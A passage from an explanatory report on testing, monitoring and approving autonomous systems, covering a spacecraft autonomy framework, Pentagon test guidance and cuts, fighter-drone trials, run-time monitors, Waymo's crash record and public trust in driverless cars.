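Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, put a similar sequence into practice. They use "trust gap" to mean that people don't trust a system enough to test it extensively, so it doesn't get the testing it needs to be trusted. (Elsewhere in this account, a trust gap is the difference between users' trust during testing and their trust in the field.) They address this problem by using each test to build the trust needed for the next.

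| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Nothing | Bad designs and rare combinations of conditions that cause trouble |
| Detailed simulation | Nothing | Unexpected interactions between parts of the spacecraft |
| Processor in the loop | The flight computer | Faults in timing and in the exchange of data |
| Hardware in the loop | Control electronics, motors and sensors as well | Differences between real and simulated equipment |
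| Robotic emulation | Physical motion, using robot arms, drones or air bearings | Sensitivity to noise, and problems with cameras |
| Flight | Everything | Performance in orbit |

At every stage, the software has to work in a closed loop, where its decisions change what it sees next. Traditional tests of spacecraft software often play back recorded data instead. Suppose a faulty controller turns the satellite one degree too far at every step. In a closed loop, the satellite is ten degrees off after ten steps. With a recording, each measurement arrives as if the previous turn had been correct, so the error never builds up.

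The team tried the sequence on a neural network that steered a small satellite. The network had to point a sensor at a target while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight computer and eight with the control hardware. The tests with the flight computer showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns. They also exposed an error in how the software calculated those commands. The team left out robotic emulation because the network did not have to interpret camera images.

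These late stages are good for finding faults but poor for measuring reliability. Even if all eight hardware tests had been successful runs of the final version, the failure rate could have been as high as 31%. The thousands of simulations put a much lower upper limit on the failure rate, but only for the simulated satellite.

In orbit, the satellite kept its sensor away from the Sun, and its orientation was typically within 5 degrees of the ground test results. The team had rerun those tests after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting position. The match therefore shows that the models were realistic for this manoeuvre, but not that they could predict the flight in advance, which Hobbs and colleagues consider nearly impossible to do exactly.

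About 21 minutes into the flight test, the satellite turned more than 30 degrees away from its target to avoid the Sun. That was the right decision, but an operator could easily have taken it for a fault. The framework recommends tests with people to examine cases like this and to teach operators what to expect. The case study documents progress on the technology scale, but it reports no measurements of operators' trust, so the satellite's trust level is unknown.

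### What the Pentagon requires and advises

Two US Department of Defense documents cover similar topics. A 2024 manual sets requirements for operational tests, while a 2025 guidebook gives advice on developmental tests and is, by its own description, "not a directive".

| | The manual requires | The guidebook advises |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic conditions | Test data that developers never see, with some cases unlike the training data | Tests that show where the system works, where it fails and where nobody can be sure |
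| Human-machine teaming | An evaluation of whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it | Tests of the system with and without people, and of each handover between them |
| Trust | An evaluation of users' confidence and their ability to interpret decisions | Separate treatment of trust and trustworthiness |
| Continuous testing | Criteria for when to test again after deployment | Automated tests each time the software changes |

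Developers can tune a system to any test they have seen, even without meaning to. The manual therefore tells testers to keep an independent dataset to themselves and to enlarge it over time. It also suggests measuring how closely the test data match the operational environment, which serves the same purpose as comparing a trial with an operational profile.

The guidebook's advice on handovers would have helped Waymo, whose cars waited at dark traffic lights in San Francisco when nobody answered their calls. The guidebook distinguishes systems that need a person's approval, systems that a person watches and can interrupt, and systems that act with no oversight. One vehicle may switch between all three. In the guidebook's example, a driverless vehicle stops at roadworks and calls a remote operator to guide it through. A tester should check both that call and what the vehicle does when nobody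 answers.

The manual does not say how to measure users' trust or how much of it is enough. The guidebook cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, as a reason to keep specific metrics out of policy. If a programme needed an average trust score of 5 out of 7 to go ahead, its managers would have a reason to choose easy missions and enthusiastic users. A requirement to report the gap between users' predictions and the results would be harder to manipulate in that way, because enthusiastic users would widen that gap.

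Neither document covers everything the armed forces now want to use. The manual excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, so it would not apply to the network that steered the satellite. The guidebook excludes software that advises people but does not act physically. A planning agent built on a language model therefore falls outside both.

Both documents still appear to be current. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, kept by the Pentagon's Defense Acquisition University, has entries up to April 2026 and shows no replacement for the instruction the manual depends on. DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, from the Pentagon's operational test office, still lists the manual on AI and autonomy alongside four others. The log omits both the manual and the September guidebook, so the lack of a cancellation notice is only moderate evidence that they are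 current. The related directive on autonomous weapons was also due for updates by September 2026.

### Cuts at the operational test office

Far fewer people now check that programmes follow the rules, though the rules themselves may have changed little. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) gives Congress and the defence secretary an independent view of whether weapons work. According to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group POGO, Congress created the office in 1983 after a series of embarrassing failures, including an anti-aircraft gun and the M16 rifle.

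In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* quotes his view that it performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of weapons. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, puts the cuts at nearly 74% of the staff and 80% of the budget. The magazine and POGO say only that the office lost more than half its staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) counts nearly 100 civilian posts lost. Some of these figures may include military staff or contractors while others do not.

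The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the reorganisation in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). GAO found that the change had streamlined some processes but left the test office less able to oversee tests. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise for some programmes. According to Breaking Defense, GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

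The office also removed 99 programmes from its oversight list, by POGO's count. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that only 15 fast-track programmes were on the list in February 2026, although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of such programmes. Outsiders cannot check which systems remain, because DOT&E's *T&E Oversight List* (2026), dated 2 July, can be opened only with a Pentagon access card.

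These cuts reduced independent scrutiny of what the armed services plan and report, but operational tests continue because each service has its own test organisation. A service that wants a new drone is now more often the main judge of whether the trial was hard enough.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are jet-powered drones that will fly into combat with crewed fighters and take orders from their pilots. General Atomics makes the YFQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril makes the YFQ-44 Fury. Both first flew in 2025, and tests since then have moved them closer to use by the pilots who will depend on them.

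By September 2026, the Vengeance was flying alongside crewed fighters, but trials of teamwork were still to come, according to *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026). Formation flights can show that the aircraft keep a safe distance and that pilots tolerate a drone nearby, but they provide little evidence of whether pilots would rely on it in a fight.

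The next step came in October, when an F-22 pilot controlled a Fury from the cockpit. *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026) calls this a first and notes that F-22s will be the first fighters to direct the drones in service. The Department of the Air Force announced it as a demonstration of "airborne tactical control" (*F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, Singsit, 2026). A Vengeance has since launched an air-to-air missile from its internal bay in an Air Force test (*YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, Singsit, 2026).

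On 3 December, the Air Force confirmed that the drones had left Creech Air Force Base in Nevada for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that two of each type flew about 1,785 miles to Florida. The exercise, led by the Air Force's 96th Test Wing since 2020, usually focuses on communications and command links.

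At Emerald Flag, the drones are due to join older and newer crewed fighters in a mock attack on enemy air power. The Air Force also plans its first live run through every step of a drone mission. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, whose unit is preparing the drones for service, expects pilots to gain "intangibles like trust in the CCA". He considers these lessons as valuable as learning whether the radio and the button for choosing a target work.

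The test team could measure trust by asking pilots to predict whether the drone will carry out each order, then comparing the predictions with the flight data. Pilots will also be flying their own aircraft, so the team should vary how busy they are.

The public record so far consists mostly of firsts, which show that something is possible. Pilots also need to know how often it works, but the Air Force has not yet published results from Emerald Flag. An exercise like this could provide evidence for level 7 on the trust scale if operators find the drones acceptable and understandable in near-operational conditions. Level 8 would need harder missions, including some in which the organisers expect the drones to fail. Level 9 would need tests with ordinary squadrons. US law already requires realistic tests of whether weapons suit "typical military users".

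Emerald Flag comes too late to affect the Air Force's decision to buy its first drones. The Air Force has already ordered production batches of both types and wants at least 500 drones by 2032. It can still use what it learns to change the software, the training and later orders. But if pilots distrust the drones because of something built into the airframe, the Air Force will already own some drones with that problem.

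### The dispute over speed

Buying a system before its tests are complete makes sense to people who think testing takes too long. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, lists slow testing as one of eight barriers to the use of AI in the US military. He cites RAND's estimate that testing accounts for 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons. The Navy awarded the contract for the Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012. The helicopter first flew about a year later but was not cleared for operations until 2019. The Navy decided to give it up in 2024.

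Ukraine moves much faster. Testing and approving an uncrewed system there took one to two years before 2022, and can now take as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." For a country fighting for survival, a delay in fielding a useful drone can lead to as many deaths as fielding a bad one too early.

Price also affects how much testing is worthwhile. Suppose a $5 million test would find a fault that makes 30% of drones fail, and the army plans to buy 1,000 of them. At $1,000 each, near the top of the usual price range for Ukraine's disposable drones, the fault would waste $300,000 worth of drones. At $100,000 each, roughly the price of an American Switchblade, it would waste $30 million. The test would pay for itself only with the more expensive drone. This calculation leaves out failed missions and injured soldiers, which could justify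 the test for the cheaper drone too.

#### Software that changes during the test

The results of a long test may also describe a version that is no longer in use. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the Pentagon's first AI chief, as saying in 2025 that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test software that needs continuous updates.

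Suppose a drone makes five test flights a day. The 300 flights without a failure needed to claim a failure rate below 1% would take 60 days. If the developer updates the software every two weeks, each version gets only 70 flights, and even if none fail, they only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 4%. Waiting for all 300 would leave the crew with software that is two months old, which can be dangerous when the enemy changes its jamming every few weeks.

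Automated tests after each update, as the guidebook recommends, are the best available compromise. They can quickly show that an update has broken something that used to work, so live flights can concentrate on what has changed. Automated tests cannot show whether operators still understand the system, so an update that changes how a drone behaves towards its crew should go back to level 5, where operators can try it in a simulator.

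#### The testers' reply

Two former directors of the test office responded in War on the Rocks (2025) to the case for speed. They argue that war is a bad time to find out that a drone cannot communicate with a ship or that its guidance fails under jamming. A later commentary in War on the Rocks adds that the Pentagon's AI office cannot take over the test office's work because it has lost staff too.

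Some of Steckler's own examples support the testers. The Pentagon's Replicator programme chose the Switchblade and delivered it fairly quickly, but limited early testing had left the drone unprepared for electronic warfare in Ukraine. The THAAD missile defence system took 16 years from contract to deployment, and the manufacturer blamed the system's failed tests on rushed development and poor quality control. Those tests revealed problems that would otherwise have reached the troops. The Fire Scout's six years included both continued development and testing, so they do not measure the time spent on testing alone.

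Ukraine's method also depends on soldiers noticing faults. They will soon notice if a drone often fails to take off, but a two-week trial with 20 flights a day has only a 24% chance of revealing a fault that makes a drone attack friendly troops once in 1,000 flights. That fault would probably appear after deployment, when crews had come to rely on the drone. Fast approval is therefore easiest to justify for cheap systems whose failures are obvious and mostly harmless to their own side. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft are far from fitting that description, because they carry missiles and fly close to crewed jets.

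Steckler also wants to keep testing but modernise it, with more investment in test environments and in teams that try to defeat a system before an enemy does. GAO has separately urged the Pentagon to involve testers earlier, test in repeated cycles and collect users' views throughout. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. These changes could speed up deployment, but they require skilled testers, and the 2025 cuts left the Pentagon with fewer.

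Cutting test stages may not get a system into use sooner. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of a US warship put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler attributes the captain's reluctance to a lack of doctrine and training. If crews had first tried the update in a realistic exercise, the captain would have had some evidence on which to decide.

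## Evidence gathered after deployment

Ordinary use can reveal faults that no affordable trial would find, because a large fleet soon encounters conditions too rare to appear in a few hundred test runs. It also shows how often a system encounters each condition and how people treat the system once they are used to it.

People near an autonomous system bear the risk while this evidence builds up. Developers therefore try to stop faults from causing harm and to find signs of trouble before anyone gets hurt.

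### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor is software that checks a system while it operates and can warn, restrict it or hand over to a backup. The online shop's block on refunds above £100 is a simple one. A monitor for a delivery robot might repeat these steps many times a second:

1. It reads the robot's speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead.
2. It calculates how far the robot would travel before stopping. At 2 metres per second, with a delay of a quarter of a second and brakes that slow the robot by 2 m/s², the distance is 2 × 0.25 + 2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1.5 metres.
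3. It adds a margin of half a metre and checks that the obstacle is at least 2 metres away.
4. If the obstacle is closer, the monitor takes control away from the main software and gives it to a backup that can only brake in a straight line.
5. It returns control once the path has been clear for three seconds, so that control does not flick back and forth.

The main software may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify, but engineers can check the rule and the backup thoroughly because both are simple. The engineers can then argue that the robot will stop in time for a stationary obstacle ahead, whatever the network does.

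That argument fails if the monitor misses a danger. A laser sensor may not detect a glass door, and if the main software uses the same sensor, it will miss the door too. The rule can also rest on a false assumption. If wet leaves halve the braking force, the robot needs 2.5 metres to stop. The monitor still brakes only when the obstacle is 2 metres away, so the robot hits it at 1 metre per second.

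The opposite failure is a needless handover. Suppose danger arises in one delivery in 1,000, and the monitor catches 99% of these cases but also steps in during 2% of safe deliveries. In 100,000 deliveries, it catches 99 dangers, misses one and stops the robot needlessly 1,998 times. About 95% of its handovers are therefore needless, and staff who repeatedly have to restart robots may be tempted to switch the monitor off. A smaller safety margin would reduce needless stops but make less allowance for conditions such as wet leaves.

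Stopping is not always safe. Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights to wait for confirmation, and some blocked intersections. A car's backup system may need to pull the car over, which is harder to verify than braking.

The monitor's log is evidence because a handover can expose a weakness in the main software without anyone getting hurt. But a rise in handovers could mean that the robot is driving worse, that the streets have become busier or that a sensor is dirty, so someone has to investigate. Some monitors also watch the operator, for example to estimate trust from overrides.

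### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator tracks an assumption in the assurance case over days or months. The developer gives each assumption a measurable signal and a threshold. If the signal crosses the threshold, the argument that the system is safe no longer holds as written, and the developer has to reopen it. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, uses indicators of this kind. For the delivery robot, they might look like this:

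| Assumption in the assurance case | Signal | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes slow the robot by at least 2 m/s² | Deceleration in every emergency stop | More than one weaker stop in 1,000 |
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a van once in 10,000 deliveries | Cases found in the robots' video | 12 or more in a week of 50,000 deliveries |
| At most half of runs are in hard conditions | Weather and crowd records | More than half in any month |
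| Staff answer 95% of requests for help within 30 seconds | Response times | Less than 95% in any hour |

The second threshold is 12, well above the five cases a week that the assumption implies, because the count varies by chance. If the assumption is true and the cases are independent, a week with 12 or more will occur about once in three and a half years. If pedestrians actually step out twice as often as assumed, the count will reach 12 in about 30% of weeks, so the developer will probably find out within a month or two. A threshold of ten would detect the change sooner but raise a false alarm more than once a year.

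These indicators can give a warning before any accident. When the brakes prove weaker than assumed, the developer can lower the robots' speed, widen the monitor's margin or keep the robots off leafy streets. Waymo introduced its confirmation routine when it had far fewer cars. If the company had tracked how long cars waited for an answer during smaller power cuts, it might have noticed the problem before December 2025.

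An indicator can only cover an assumption that someone has written down. Nobody would have set a threshold for sliding partitions in the warehouse, so developers still have to investigate accidents and near misses that no indicator predicted.

### Evidence with an expiry date and an owner

Indicators reopen the case when a signal changes, but an AI agent's memory can change its behaviour without any obvious signal or new version number. Richard and colleagues describe a military system that tracks ships from one watch to the next. It passes on its own inferences along with sensor observations, and the officer taking over can't tell them apart.

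They propose that when testers cannot produce evidence to settle a doubt, the approval should have defined expiry conditions and an assigned owner. An authority outside the test organisation usually decides whether to field a system, weighing the testers' judgement against operational need, cost and schedule. Under the proposal, that authority would have to decide again whenever the evidence expired, which makes fielding "a continuing act". Aircraft already work somewhat like this, since they must pass regular inspections to stay in service.

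Test results for the shop's refund agent might expire after 90 days, or earlier if the agent gains a new tool or its memory doubles. A named manager would then have to repeat the test, reduce the agent's permissions or switch it off. Without a named manager, the expiry date could easily pass unnoticed.

The weak point is the renewal of the approval. Richard and colleagues found that standard regression testing, which checks whether an update has broken anything, offers no method for setting a new baseline when behaviour has changed but the configuration has not. Monitoring is also more mature for data than for the behaviour of agents. A manager could therefore renew the approval using a test that misses the change. A manager with a cost target also has a reason not to check too closely, so it would be safer for someone else to approve the renewal.

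### Approval and reporting on the road

Road regulators are beginning to combine approval before deployment with checks afterwards. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists it as UN Regulation 185, covering cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

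The maker has to present a safety case, an assurance case about safety, showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Several kinds of evidence support it:

- Audits examine how the maker manages safety, as Autonomous Vehicle International reports.
- Simulations, track tests and road tests examine the driving. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* lists all three.
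- Monitoring continues after deployment, and the maker's safety management has to cover the system's whole life.

Audits, track tests, road tests and monitoring in service each make up for a weakness in the others. A track test can show whether a car brakes for a cyclist, which an audit cannot, but only in a few arranged situations. A road test takes place in real traffic but is too short to include many rare events. Monitoring in service covers the rare events, but it finds some faults only after they have caused harm.

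The forum adopted two sets of rules under separate treaties. The first, Regulation 185, takes effect automatically for every member state that does not object or opt out, under the procedure set out in a notice from the United Nations (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that states can choose whether to write the second set into their own law. The United States belongs only to the treaty for this second set. The draft of the second set also required vehicles to record safety-relevant data.

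The treaty gives states six months to object, so Regulation 185 seems more likely to enter into force in early 2027 than in the month or so that Autonomous Vehicle International expected it to take. There is no record yet of how well the monitoring works. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, calls the rules a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

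The United States does not require federal approval before automated vehicles are deployed, but since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving them. Companies do not have to report mileage. Ten crashes in a month would be alarming if the vehicles had driven 100,000 miles, but excellent if they had driven 10 million. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats crash reports as a way to spot safety problems, and studies that relate crashes to miles driven as stronger evidence. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors do not, so nobody can calculate meaningful crash rates for them (Axios, *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, 2026).

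### Waymo's crash record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. The company's Waymo Safety Impact page gives the following rates for crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
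| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row counts about three crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. Because the count is so small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The count may also rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this row until it has the police report. The row does not show whether Waymo has met the zero-failure bound, which requires 275 million miles without a death. The total mileage is close to that figure, but the row combines deaths with serious injuries.

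The benchmark comes from police records of crashes in the same areas. It covers passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo uses, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes, assuming that 32% go unreported.

#### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless and supervised automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate of 4.06.

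The reduction varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate. None of Waymo's crashes was fatal, but human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so the study provides almost no evidence about deaths.

The estimated crash rate for human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS use 1.27. Waymo's figure focuses on the dense areas where its cars drive and includes unreported crashes, whereas the IIHS figure covers police-reported crashes across the wider urban area. The resulting reductions in injury crashes differ much less, at 90% and 76%, partly because IIHS also left out Waymo's most minor crashes. Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers under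 either benchmark, but the exact percentage depends on which one is used.

#### Criticism of the comparison

Gizmodo's *Maybe we should pump the brakes* points out that Waymo employees co-wrote much of the research the company cites. Waymo replied that the papers have been peer-reviewed and that it makes the raw data available. The IIHS study answers part of this criticism, but it too relies on Waymo's mileage figures and the operators' crash descriptions.

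Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because they have no occupants to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in IIHS's 64 crashes had no one on board. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) studied the more severe crashes of all American driverless operators from 2021 to 2024. Someone was injured in 28% of them, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. When the driverless car had people in it, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between 28% and 66%.

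By a rough calculation, Waymo's injury rate would rise from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles if all of its crashes caused injuries as often as those with people on board. Removing the adjustment for unreported crashes would cut the human benchmark from 3.77 to about 2.56. With both changes, Waymo's rate would still be 59% lower than the human benchmark.

Teoh and colleagues add that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it does not make a car "safe". A comparison with professional drivers would be tougher. The group Impact NYC concluded that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire fleet but more serious or fatal ones. Miller, who writes a transport newsletter, says that finding is wrong. Waymo says no public data are good enough for a full comparison with taxis.

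A clearer gap is that both comparisons leave out freeways, which account for about a quarter of human driving, according to Gizmodo. The comparisons therefore offer no evidence about the roads from which California barred Waymo in November 2026. Crash rates also omit other harms, such as the 40-minute delay to an ambulance during the San Francisco power cut.

The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* puts Waymo's rate of serious injuries at about a tenth of that of human drivers. Safety engineer Philip Koopman's newsletter replied that Waymo's claims are overstated and that he expects it will take years to learn the net effect at scale. For injury crashes on city streets, the evidence favours Waymo's supporters, because the reduction holds under different benchmarks and unfavourable assumptions. Koopman's caution is much more justified for deaths, freeways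 and other companies' cars.

### Whether trust has followed the record

Few Americans have ridden in a driverless car, and those who have are much more comfortable with the idea. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 5% had taken a ride (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). A survey of 8,567 adults in February and March found that 7% had (Batur and Pendyala, *America meets the self-driving car*). JD Power (2024), a market research company, found a similar difference in comfort between riders and non-riders two years earlier.

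| Survey | Answer counted | People who had ridden | People who had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala | Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% |
| JD Power, 2024 | Confident when riding | 76% | 20% |

Riding may build trust, but people who already trust the cars are also more likely to book one. If riding caused the whole difference in comfort between riders and non-riders in Batur and Pendyala's survey, raising the share of riders from 7% to 20% would lift overall comfort from 25% to 31%, but if the difference came entirely from who chooses to ride, comfort would not change. In 2024, 34% of people who lived in cities with robotaxis but had never used one were confident. This suggests seeing the cars helps, though companies may have started in cities where people were already more receptive. Researchers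 could settle whether riding builds trust by giving free rides to randomly chosen volunteers and surveying all the volunteers before and after.

Confidence in self-driving vehicles has hardly changed among the public as a whole. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports a consumer confidence index of 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026. Meanwhile, Waymo's driverless mileage grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and June 2026. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) reports that American drivers' comfort with robotaxis fell over the period it covers.

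Recent evidence is mixed. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, October 2026) reports that Americans may be warming to robotaxis. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* shows that people's impression of the company has worsened, but more of them would consider using it. In Britain, 73% of people are uneasy about driverless cars, the highest share in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*.

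Better crash statistics may not change many minds. CoMotion's *Robotaxis’ public opinion problem* cites a survey in which 53% of Americans said they would never take a self-driving taxi, and 42% would still refuse if assured it was completely safe. Trust also depends on what is at stake. In JD Power's 2026 study, 54% had high trust in a driverless car to pick up food, but only 31% trusted one to transport children.

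Trust has therefore not tracked the safety record, except perhaps among riders. This is not clear evidence of undertrust, because most of these surveys asked about driverless cars in general, and only Waymo has published a record long enough to judge. Feeling comfortable with driverless cars is also different from predicting how safe they are, so measuring the calibration gap would require asking people how many injury crashes they expect from a Waymo and from a human driver over the same distance.

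### The objection that companies test on the public

Some critics object to gathering evidence from deployed systems at all. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier relays the argument that a drug company could not excuse deaths in a trial by saying that some patients would have died anyway. Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, a pedestrian who crosses in front of a robotaxi has not consented to the risk. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, three in four Americans wanted communities to have a say in how transport uses AI, and people who had ridden in a driverless car were just as likely to want this as those who had not.

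Defenders can reply that companies limit the exposure and increase it in steps. According to Teoh and colleagues, Waymo drove only 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. Human drivers there have about 4.6 police-reported crashes per million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had crashed ten times as often, they would have had only three or four such crashes in 2020. Waiting would also have meant more injuries if Waymo's own comparison is right that its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes so far than human drivers would have had.

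Releasing a software update in small steps protects people from obvious faults but not from rare ones. Between September 2025 and June 2026, Waymo's cars averaged about 16 million driverless miles a month. At that rate, an update that caused one extra serious crash per 5 million miles would lead to about three a month across the whole fleet. If Waymo first installed the update on 5% of its cars, the first of those crashes would occur after about six months on average, and few developers would wait that long. Run-time monitors and safety performance indicators matter most for faults like this, because they may reveal the problem before a crash does.

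The reply also works only if each step depends on the results of the one before. Schneier considers both arguments compelling. The case for continuing is strong for Waymo on the city streets where it has a record, and much weaker for a company that publishes no mileage, because outsiders cannot tell whether its results justify expanding further. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report their miles every month, by location and by whether a person was supervising. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system is not good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion continuously.

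## Turning users' experience into requirements that can be tested

A company that surveys people after deployment learns about their concerns when its cars are already on their streets. It can learn about these concerns earlier by turning what people value and fear into requirements and testing the cars against those requirements before release.

Safety rules alone are not enough to turn users' experience into testable requirements. In the crowded market square described by Abeywickrama and colleagues, an automated car that waits for a clear path is safest but may never get across, while one that creeps forward makes progress. Both cars could satisfy the rule "never touch a pedestrian", so the developer can't use that rule to choose between them.

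Abeywickrama and colleagues conclude that "optimal safety does not imply optimal trust", because people may reject a system that follows every rule. They also point out that many social norms, such as how closely a car may approach someone choosing fruit at a stall, have no written standard. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) suggests that where standards are missing or immature, expert groups representing the system's stakeholders should define and rank the qualities that matter.

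### From a fear to a pass mark

A developer can get from people's experience to a decision in five steps. For the market square, they might go like this:

1. Collect what people value and fear. Riders may dread being stuck in the crowd, while shoppers may dread a car that nudges them out of the way.
2. Choose an indicator for each concern. For riders, it could be the share of crossings that take less than five minutes. For shoppers, it could be the share who tell an interviewer that the car pushed them aside.
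3. Set a threshold for each indicator, such as at least 90% of crossings and at most 5% of shoppers.
4. Test with representative people on ordinary market days, including people with pushchairs, white canes or poor hearing.
5. Decide by a rule that everyone knew before the test.

The table gives invented results for three driving styles.

| Driving style | Pedestrians touched | Crossings within five minutes | Shoppers who felt pushed aside |
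|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for a clear path | 0 | 15% | 0% |
| Creeps at 2 km/h | 0 | 93% | 4% |
| Advances at 5 km/h | 0 | 99% | 20% |

All three styles satisfy the safety rule in this test, but only creeping meets the other two thresholds. If no style had met both, the developer could have narrowed the operational design domain by keeping the car out of the square during market hours.

The second and third steps are the easiest to get wrong. Shoppers who now avoid the square because of the car will never be interviewed, so the indicator leaves out the people who mind the car most. The 5% threshold is a value judgement, and riders and shoppers may disagree about it.

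Salehi Fathabadi (2026), in *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI*, proposes that stakeholders settle such conflicts in workshops. They would also check that the formal version of each requirement still matches what they meant. The proposal has no empirical validation yet, and Salehi Fathabadi acknowledges that a few representatives may have to stand in for millions of users with conflicting values.

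A requirement may also need to change after release. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that a change in users' trust can force developers to revise a specification even when the system operates safely. For example, if shoppers came to find the creeping car menacing, the developer might have to slow it down even though it had never hurt anyone.

### A threshold of 90%

Suppose a developer requires that at least 90% of riders feel safe, and 93 of 100 riders in the test say they did. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 97%, so the result is compatible with a car in which only 87% of all riders would feel safe. The developer therefore doesn't yet know whether the car meets the requirement.

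The decision rule strongly affects which cars pass. If the developer accepts any result of 90 or more out of 100, a car in which only 87% of riders feel safe will pass almost one test in four. A stricter developer could require the whole interval to lie above 90%. At least 96 of the 100 riders would then have to feel safe, and a car with a true figure of 93% would pass only about one test in six. The remedy is to ask more people. With 400 riders, a result of 93% would just meet the stricter rule.

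The choice of riders can also change the test result. Suppose 80 of the 100 riders had used a driverless car before, and 78 of them felt safe. The other 20 were new to it, and 15 of them felt safe.

- If the developer had tested only the 80 experienced riders, the result would have been 97.5%, with an interval from 91% to 99%. The car would have passed.
- With all 100 riders, the result is 93% and the question stays open.
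- If half of the service's customers will be newcomers, the best estimate is 0.5 × 97.5% + 0.5 × 75%, or about 86%, which is below the threshold.

The last figure comes from reweighting the results by type of rider, just as testers reweight results by weather to match an operational profile. The requirement therefore has to specify which riders it covers and in what proportions. Even then, all three figures leave out people who are too frightened to get in. The wording of the question also affects the answers, as it does in any trust questionnaire.

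### Rules for a care robot

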